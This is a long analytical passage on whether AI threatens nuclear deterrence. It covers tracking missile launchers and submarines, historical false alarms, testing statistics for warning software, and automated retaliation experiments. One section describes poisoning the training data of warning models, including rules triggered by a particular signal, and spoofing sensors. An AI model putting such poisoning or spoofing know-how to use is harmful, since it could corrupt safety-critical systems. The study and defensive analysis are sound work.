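*Hide and Seek* (2021), by Thomas MacDonald, calculates in more detail what radar satellites could do. MacDonald ran many simulations of satellite constellations with random variations, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's location, and worked out how to cover the remaining area with warheads. He found that tracking would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that the target could still defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Li Bin, of Tsinghua University, had reached a similar result in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), which examined a proposed American radar system and China's DF-31 missile. He doubted that the satellites could follow the missiles persistently,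 though he did not think the missiles were safe, given the size of the American arsenal. Long and Green objected that Li had considered only satellite radar and left out intercepted signals, ground sensors and drones. The same objection applies to MacDonald's result, which also covers only radar satellites.

Many countermeasures need no advanced technology. Crews can hide under bridges or in tunnels, and soldiers can hang netting over long stretches of road. Driving at 70 km/h instead of 50 almost doubles the area an attacker must search. In a war, the targeted country might also shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage.

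Decoys work by fooling the classifier. If 150 convincing decoys accompany the 50 launchers, an attacker that needs eight warheads for each target needs 1,600 warheads instead of 400. A classifier that rejects 90% of the decoys and recognizes 95% of the real launchers reduces that number to about 500, but it also mistakes two or three real launchers for decoys, so the attacker does not fire at them.

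The historical record supports both sides. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor guide to nuclear war because nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places, their crews avoided radio, and the pilots carried conventional weapons that had to hit a precise spot. By contrast, American agencies spent years studying Soviet patrol patterns and intercepting signals. Much of that record is still secret, so Long and Green can show a large effort and some successes but no overall rate of detection. In the 1980s, American officials aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet mobile missiles. Destroying that share of a force of 50 missiles would leave between 12 and 25.

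### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. The US Navy was good at this in the late 1960s and 1970s. Soviet submarines were loud, and the short range of their missiles forced them to enter the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. SOSUS, a network of American microphones on the seabed, detected them from hundreds of miles away. Even at its peak, such a network could locate a submarine only to within a radius of about 97 kilometers, according to Finabel (2026), an organization of European armies. Aircraft and attack submarines then had to search that area, which is roughly the size of Belgium. American submarines trailed Soviet ones so closely that they collided at least three times in 1970.

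The Soviet navy then built longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in defended waters near home. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since the 1980s, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its former advantage (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). Submarines have become much quieter, and a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

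His argument depends partly on the mathematics of search. Let *T* be the time a searcher would need to sweep an area once. If the submarine moves at random, the chance of having found it after a time *t* is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Searching for as long as one full sweep takes gives a 63% chance of finding the submarine. Searching three times as long gives 95%, and between four and five times as long gives 99%. No amount of searching gives 100%, because the submarine may move into water that the searcher has already covered. AI could shorten *T*, the time one sweep takes, by detecting a submarine from farther away, but the last few percentage points would still take the longest to gain.

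False alarms make submarines harder to find. Sonar software searching a large area may have to decide millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 false contacts, perhaps in an area with only a handful of real submarines. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false contacts but miss more real submarines, as with missile warning. Tracking software then has to work out which contacts belong to the same moving object. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above some density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

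AI can get more out of a sonar recording than older software could. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection. Sanchez describes the gain as evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Ocean warming may also be helping submarines stay hidden. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied in the North Atlantic and the Western Pacific.

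Other specialists expect submarines to become easier to find. A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, suggested that AI linking sensors on ships, aircraft and drones could make the oceans as transparent by the 2030s as radar made the skies. *Transparent Oceans?*, from the ANU National Security College in Australia, gives a pessimistic forecast of submarines' ability to stay hidden by the 2050s. These forecasts assume that somebody builds and maintains an enormous sensor network. Underwater drones have limited endurance and risk exposing themselves when they transmit. The most sensitive methods of combining sensor data also need the raw data rather than short reports, so they depend on communication links that an opponent can jam or cut.

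The submarine's owner can use the same technology, which is easier to install close to home. Suppose China's seabed sensors are three times as likely, in any given hour, to detect an intruding American attack submarine as the intruder is to detect a Chinese missile submarine. The intruder then has a three in four chance of being detected first. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its follower past those sensors.

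American missile submarines are safer still, because they can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to doubt that these submarines would survive. If there is a new era of counterforce, it therefore threatens some countries far more than others.

### How many weapons would survive

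If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. On average, 2.5 launchers would survive. To have a 50% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 98.6% chance of destroying each one.

Independence is a doubtful assumption when the same software identifies every launcher. A new kind of camouflage that hides one launcher from the classifier may hide 50, and one jammed link may interrupt tracking everywhere. The table compares three invented cases, each with an average success rate of 95%. The middle case has a 10% chance of a shared failure that cuts the success rate to 54.5%, and otherwise the rate is 99.5%.

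| How failures occur | Chance that no launcher survives | Chance that ten or more survive | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8% | Less than 0.1% | 2.5 |
| Partly through a shared failure | 70% | 10% | 2.5 |
| All together or not at all | 95% | 5% | 2.5 |

Shared failures make both complete success and disaster much more likely, but an attacker looking only at the average number of survivors would see no difference. The table's figures are also favorable to the attacker, because they assume that the 95% already allows for the shared failure. If planners measured 95% on ordinary days and overlooked a 10% chance that decoys would halve that figure, the chance of complete success would be 7% and the average number of survivors would be almost five.

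The attacker must also sink the submarines. Stefanick lists 11 Russian missile submarines. If all were at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of sinking each, at least one would escape 43% of the time. According to Winter-Levy, a single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

Missile defense might stop missiles from a few surviving launchers, so a strike that leaves two or three launchers is more tempting than one that leaves 20. AI could help tell warheads from decoys in flight. But Winter-Levy cited a figure suggesting that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but could not stop Russia's, could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Attackers can also add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors.

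### If one country's AI moves far ahead

Most of these estimates assume that the target has time to respond. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could itself be dangerous. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether AI with general human-level abilities would break second-strike deterrence. Lalwani agrees that very rapid progress could change the calculation.

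How much an AI breakthrough would expose hidden nuclear forces depends largely on whether it is in software or hardware. Better software cannot find a submarine from sounds that no sensor recorded, and a new worldwide network of ocean sensors would take years to build, in view of the countries it threatened. Launchers are more vulnerable than submarines to a sudden advance in software, since existing satellites may already have recorded evidence that nobody has had time to analyze. An attacker could also bypass the search by hacking into a navy's network, and might then learn where its submarines patrol or delay an order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess from outside.

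### Whether a leader would trust the answer

A president would have to act on an estimate that nobody could fully test. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Officers could show that the software had predicted where launchers turned up on ordinary days. But even after 100 such trials without a system-wide failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The trials would also be weak evidence of how the software would perform in a crisis, when the target might bring out decoys and use routes it had kept in reserve. A rehearsal against the whole force at once might look like the start of a real attack.

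Military officers can be confident despite such doubts. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" that the Navy could do something serious to Soviet missile submarines at short notice. In the early 1960s, after satellite photographs indicated that the Soviet Union had no operational missile force, John F. Kennedy ordered a first-strike plan but did not use it. A leader who expected an attack within the hour might accept worse odds than Kennedy had, because the decision to strike first depends on the danger of waiting as well as the chance of success.

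### Whether fear alone would change the target's posture

A target can be alarmed even if it doubts that a disarming strike would destroy its whole force. In the independent case above, the attacker has only an 8% chance of destroying all 50 launchers, which could discourage it from trying. But if the target's government thinks it needs at least five surviving launchers to deter an attack, it has only a 10% chance of keeping that many.

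If the target doubled its force to 100 launchers, its chance of keeping at least five would rise to 56%. If it stayed at 50 launchers and used decoys and netting to cut the attacker's success rate from 95% to 80%, the chance would be 98%. Hiding launchers better can therefore protect a force more than building additional ones, and it gives the rival less reason to expect an attack.

Long and Green cite evidence that Soviet leaders took the threat to their submarines seriously, even in home waters. Soviet leaders had spies inside the US Navy, while civilian analysts in the West doubted that the Navy could carry out the threat. Long and Green expect a country facing American tracking today to disperse its weapons, delegate launch authority or raise its alert level in a crisis, and they warn of an expensive arms race with China.

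## False alarms and the shortage of data for training and testing

A government that raises its alert level because it fears for its hidden weapons has less time to correct a false warning. False warnings have happened many times, and declassified records describe several in detail.

Most alarms are dismissed at an early stage. In 1980, American officers handled warnings through three levels of conference call. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders and began steps to protect forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), lists 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 through June 1980, about seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats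 to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

The two less serious of the four alarms began with real objects in the sky. On October 3, 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told the White House that the radar had reported this "with high confidence", but the object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. On March 15, 1980, Soviet submarine crews fired four missiles in training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

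### The 1979 training scenario

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Jimmy Carter, reports that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. Operators had seen false warnings before, but Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this one had all the signatures of an attack on command centers, bombers and missile silos.

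NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing, and neither had the satellites. Because SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computer, their staff noticed the mismatch within a minute. Officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared.

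Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, without the president aboard. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of nuclear forces. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* differs, reporting that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote within weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he was defending the system he ran.

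Brown also wrote that new rules on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data went out as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the first error to a computer at a new radar site that treated a simulated target as real on March 5, and the second to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position on March 6. NORAD had warned everyone involved in the second test 72 hours ahead. Staff recognized both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

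### The 1980 chip failure

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD said it had no sign of any launch. The display then cleared, but later showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, missile counts began to appear at the Pentagon too. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

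A failing 46-cent chip produced the false missile counts. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent out messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens took their data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

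Hart and Goldwater write that officers concluded within minutes that the data was wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and each command post was seeing a different attack. But the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that 32 minutes passed before the threat assessment conference ended. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

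On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. Programmers had installed a software trap to catch it, but the trap failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again in an alert that lasted 17 minutes. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper, lists what these alarms shared with a six-second alarm on May 28: the same computer configuration, different numbers at different posts, and sudden jumps to counts such as 200 or 2,000.

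NORAD then made three changes that did not require better sensors. It reformatted the line checks, gave its staff a display of outgoing messages, and told SAC's duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct sensor data before crews were alerted.

### The 1983 Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers validated satellite warnings. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year. An alarm signaled the launch of one American missile, then four more.

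Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the probable cause of the false alarm from the positions of the satellite, the sun and the missile fields. The satellite viewed the fields, in Montana, at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the satellite and the fields so that high clouds acted as mirrors, and the reflections looked like rocket plumes. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, which fits this explanation.

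Petrov took no action. He believed that the United States would open a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites, and that ground radar showed nothing unusual minutes later. The length of the alarm is uncertain. Soviet radar could detect missiles up to 15 minutes before impact and the satellites perhaps 30, so radar could have shown the alarm to be false only after about 15 minutes.

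Petrov's reasoning matched the design of the Soviet warning system. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) finds that the system mainly had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and never had to detect isolated launches. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have dismissed a real attack by five missiles aimed at Moscow's command posts.

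### The 1995 Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, a radar crew at Olenegorsk in northwestern Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile off the Norwegian coast. Its altitude and range resembled those of the Trident II, an American submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Russian planners had considered that a single missile might explode at high altitude to blind their radars before a larger attack.

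It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. This took minutes according to several of the accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), and about half an hour according to one.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm was. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10. He thought it very unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin, and plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia's government had reason to remind the West of its arsenal during a humiliating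 war in Chechnya, and the officers who ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by another service. The evidence that Russia nearly launched its missiles is weak, but nobody disputes that the advance notice of the rocket launch failed to arrive.

### A safe system or luck

American officials considered the handling of the 1979 and 1980 alarms a success. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step and starting bomber engines is far from sending the bombers to attack. The details partly support this view. Designers had given the command posts direct sensor data to check NORAD's output, and the check worked.

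Critics think officials learned too little. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarizes Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm or if relations had been more tense. Such a coincidence is unlikely but plausible. If the Soviet Union had tested 200 missiles a year (an invented figure), the chance of a test during a given 32-minute alarm would be about 1%. The satellites would then have detected a real launch while officers were checking them to confirm that there had been none.

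Luck probably mattered more in 1983. The radar check would have come late, the satellites were new, and the outcome depended on what one officer believed about American strategy.

The number of safe outcomes proves very little about the risk. If there have been four serious alarms and all ended safely, the chance of disaster in each could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Also, nobody would be left to study an alarm that ended in disaster. How officers recognized the errors is better evidence, and it favors systems that let them compare a warning with its source.

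A false warning can also reach senior officials before the correction does. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at 3 a.m. about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when a third call canceled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, though the hour fits the June 1980 false alarm at least as well.

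Repairs removed particular causes of false alarms, but new ones kept appearing. After 1979 NORAD built a separate $16 million test facility so that programmers no longer had to test software on the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, judged that the test-data and chip failures had been preventable. It added that erroneous launch reports could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring.

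Repeated false alarms might also teach officers to ignore a real one, as Brown worried in 1980. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after officers had recognized the June 3 data as false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

Some of the data needed to train machine learning systems for missile warning is plentiful. American satellites already compare the heat of a suspected launch with signatures from earlier launches, and every missile test or space launch adds another example. By 2000 Russia also had more than 15 years of observations of natural phenomena that can resemble a missile. Engineers can therefore train and test a classifier on real data to distinguish rockets from sunlight.

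They can't do the same for the question a president would ask, which is whether the rockets are an attack. None of the 3,850 conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted involved an attack. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time, but it would be useless because it could never detect a real one.

The examples of attacks must come from exercises and simulations, whose designers decide what an attack looks like. If they share Petrov's belief that an attack means hundreds of missiles, software trained on their examples will learn the same assumption. Simulated data may also be cleaner than real data, with no broken sensors or late messages. A model can then score well by detecting signs of a simulation that will not be present in a real attack. Secrecy and legal limits on nuclear data make such flaws even harder to detect.

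*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 exercise scenario for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything the sensors would show. That depends on where the AI gets its data. If it relied on NORAD's computer, it would have had nothing to contradict the scenario, and it might well have learned what an attack looks like from the same exercises. But an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had the evidence that officers used to reject the scenario.

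### Unfamiliar inputs, poisoning and spoofing

A classifier can fail badly on something its training data did not include. It typically divides a total score of 100% among the labels it has. If those are "missile" and "sunlight", an odd reflection that resembles neither may still be scored as 90% missile because it is slightly more like the missiles in the training data. An officer could easily mistake that score for a 90% chance that a missile is in flight.

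Such surprises affected warning systems long before machine learning. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. The clouds of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket also caught operators or designers unprepared.

Engineers can add software that flags any input unlike the training data. But a real attack might also be unlike that data, since it could involve new missiles, jammed radars and damaged satellites. Officers who treat a flagged warning as probably false may dismiss a real attack, while those who treat it as probably real risk reporting a false alarm as an attack, as Petrov could have done.

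An opponent can also create the surprise. Spoofing feeds false signals to a working system, for example with a decoy that imitates a rocket plume or a cyberattack that inserts a radar track. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters some of the training examples so that the model learns a wrong rule, perhaps one that applies only when a particular signal is present. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 32 specialists, mentions language models as a new route for data poisoning. It also reports the concern that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if new technology makes the human's information unreliable.

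Many of the best examples of a rival's missiles come from the rival's own tests, which makes missile warning unusually vulnerable to deception. A country could change how its missiles burn or maneuver in tests and keep the normal behavior for war. The other side's engineers would then train their warning systems on misleading data, without anyone breaking into a computer. This would be expensive, and the country would give up realistic tests of its own weapons.

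A rival planning an attack would want the software to miss it. A third party might prefer a false alarm, and so might a rival that wanted officers to get used to ignoring alarms.

### Explanations that arrive too late

On June 3, 1980, officers could see that the data was wrong because the missile counts changed erratically and no sensor supported them. If software had reduced the same information to "attack: 97%", they would have had much less to inspect, and they would rarely have learned more by examining the model's internal workings.

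Engineers can produce partial explanations, such as a list of the sensor readings that most affected the result. These can be very useful in an investigation lasting weeks. But a president with seven minutes also needs someone to check the explanation, which can itself be wrong. Podvig noted that warning procedures already have to be almost automatic, which leaves little or no time to recognize an error. Experiments on automation bias can measure how often people defer to a machine that reports high confidence under such pressure.

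Showing the raw data next to an AI's conclusion would let officers check it faster. An officer who sees an AI's warning beside a blank satellite display can tell that something is wrong without understanding the model.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

If attacks are rare enough, nearly all the alarms from even an extremely accurate system can be false. In a hypothetical example, a system assesses 10,000 events a year, raises a false alarm once in a million events and never misses an attack. The chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 10,000.

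The expected number of false alarms is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01 a year, which is one per century. The expected number of real alarms is 0.0001 a year. So:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

An officer who knew only that the system was wrong once in a million events might think the alarm was almost certainly real. In fact 99 alarms out of 100 would be false. The result depends on both the error rate and the danger of attack:

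| Yearly chance of attack | False alarms per event assessed | False alarms expected per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 50% |

The top row is close to the American record in 1979 and 1980, if an alarm means an event that led to a threat assessment conference. Of about 3,850 conferences in those years, four were threat assessment conferences.

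An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but leaders may misjudge the risk of attack. Suppose they believe there is a 1% chance of attack today. The system assesses about 27 events a day, so the chance of a false alarm today is about 0.003%, and there is a 99.7% chance that an alarm would be real. If the true chance of attack today is instead one in a million, there is only about a 4% chance that an alarm would be real. The alarm would look the same in both cases. False alarms may also be more frequent in a crisis, when armed forces are moving and an opponent may be interfering with sensors.

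### A second type of sensor

Independent evidence can make an alarm much more likely to be real. Suppose the system raises an alarm only if radar confirms the satellite warning, and radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. With the original figures, the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.01 to 0.00001 a year, and the chance that an alarm is real rises from 1% to 91%.

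Dual phenomenology, the use of two types of sensor that detect different physical signals, helps identify false alarms. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from an infrared sensor but gives no radar echo. Soviet planners proposed the same approach in 1972, combining satellites with radars.

The benefit disappears quickly if both checks can fail for the same reason. If 10% of the satellites' false alarms come from something that also fools the radar, the chance that an alarm is real drops from 91% to 9%. If only 1% of them do, the chance is 48%.

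Two AI systems can share causes of failure that are hard to see, even if different companies build them and one analyzes satellite images while the other analyzes radar tracks. If both companies train on the same simulated attacks, both models may learn the same wrong idea of what an attack looks like. A research rocket like Norway's produces a real plume and a real radar track, so both sensors would detect it correctly, but both models might mistake it for an attack. Two models are also not independent if they read the same corrupted data stream.

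In 1980, the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, but the other sensors reported only to NORAD. An officer at another command post who doubted NORAD's version of the data from those other sensors had no separate copy to check.

Requiring two sensors to agree increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each sensor independently detects 95% of real attacks, both will detect only about 90% of them. Officers must also wait for the radar data.

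### How much testing would be enough

Engineers could try to show by testing that an AI system really does have a false-alarm rate below one in a million. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To have 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system with failure rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. When *p* is small, this takes about 3 ÷ *p* trials, or about three million for a rate of one in a million. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 4.7 million.

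At 10,000 real events a year, three million trials would take 300 years. None of the 3,850 conferences held in 1979 and 1980 led to a missile attack conference. By the same arithmetic, that record shows only that the rate of alarms reaching that level was below about one in 1,300.

A computer can run three million simulated trials far more quickly than real ones, but the trials must be independent and resemble what the system will meet in use. If programmers create them by slightly varying 100 basic scenarios, they have tested something closer to 100 cases than to three million. If the simulator leaves out reflections from high clouds, no number of runs will show how the system handles them. Retraining the model also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded.

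Missed attacks are even harder to test for. To be 95% confident that a system detects at least 99% of attacks, engineers would need to test it on about 300 real attacks without a single miss.

Testing creates risks of its own. The scenario of November 1979 and the two errors of March 1980 all came from tests. Using a separate facility avoids most of this danger, but the final check of a system must use its real connections, and NORAD's staff had problems at that stage.

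### Comparing AI with the present system

This arithmetic also applies to the existing system. Nobody has tested human officers or conventional software three million times either. Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that it only has to be better than that system, not nearly perfect.

Some applications look promising. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. AI might also detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes them for an attack. Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warning among the main opportunities. Agahi cautions that software good at detecting launches may still lack the political and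 military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

AI should be compared with the warning system as it was after repairs. An AI that looked for contradictions between sensors and displays would probably have caught the chip failure of June 1980, but so would the error checks that NORAD added afterward, which did not use AI.

A fair test would run the AI alongside the current system for years, on the same live data, without showing its results to the officers on duty. Analysts would count the false alarms from each. If the current system produced ten low-level false alarms a year and the AI five, and their errors were unrelated, about five years of data would usually be enough to show the difference. If the rates were one false alarm per century and one every two centuries, the same test would take thousands of years.

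Such a trial can show whether AI reduces the everyday errors that occupy duty officers, but not whether it reduces the very rare ones that might reach a president. Analysts would have to rely on weaker evidence for those. They could replay data from old false alarms that nobody had used in training, hire specialists to spoof the sensors, and measure how often the AI and the existing software fail on the same event. Crews would have to take part in some of the tests, since an AI that makes fewer mistakes could still lead to worse decisions if officers stopped looking at the sensor data.

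The AI's purpose also affects how much proof of its reliability is needed. If software only warns officers that a sensor may be faulty, its worst error is to make them doubt a real attack, and a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate. Software that can raise an alarm by itself could, at worst, help start an unintended war.

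## Wargames and survey experiments with people

The Soviet Union automated part of nuclear retaliation as well as warning, in the backup system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. The system has never had to respond to a nuclear attack. Researchers who want to know how people would respond to such a system, or to a machine's advice in a crisis, therefore have to use hypothetical crises in wargames and survey experiments.

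### Automated retaliation

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how Perimeter worked. Once activated, it used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found that a communications link to the leadership was dead, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. That official still had to decide whether to launch, so Perimeter was only partly automated. Some form of it may still be in service.

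A false satellite warning could not have met these conditions, because Perimeter required an actual explosion. A leader who trusted the system would have had less reason to launch on warning, since retaliation could follow even if he died waiting for proof. But a nuclear accident during a communications failure might have looked like an attack on the leadership, and the official in the bunker might have had little way to check.

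Automation can also make a threat more believable. Schelling's example was the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. When a government threatens a nuclear-armed rival, the rival may reasonably think it is bluffing, because carrying out the threat would probably bring retaliation, but a computer programmed to launch would do so despite that risk.

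This works only if the rival knows about the system and thinks it may be on. It also commits the government to the machine's errors. If a sensor mistakes an airliner for a strike aircraft, the missile may launch even though the rival has done what the government demanded.

In 2019, on the commentary site War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to order retaliation before an attack wrecked the command network.

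The proposal addresses a weakness, since submarines that survive an attack can't retaliate if nobody with authority can reach them. But more durable communications and a clear line of succession would address it without automating the decision to retaliate. A system based on machine learning would also be harder to inspect than Perimeter, which followed a few fixed rules. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear systems, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

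### An automated threat over Estonia

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that a country could use automation offensively, by seizing territory and then threatening anyone who tried to take it back. They tested this idea on the British public and on members of parliament (MPs).

The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is committed to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would give the order himself. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning network detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American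 intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangement.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. They also said how far they would support Britain in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake. The table shows the effect of automation on these answers.

| Participants | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the line | Estimated chance of accidental use |
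|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the 2023 experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when Putin would decide. The 2024 version left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but they were no longer clearly more willing to back down. The effect on willingness to fight therefore seems fairly fragile, at least among the public.

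The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. The gap of nine percentage points is a net change of about ten MPs, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if automation had no effect. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for retreating. The experiment did not test either explanation.

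The size of the effect also depends on how one measures it. The MPs first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found that an explicit nuclear threat with Putin in charge raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and that automating the threat raised it by another 0.18, about half as much.

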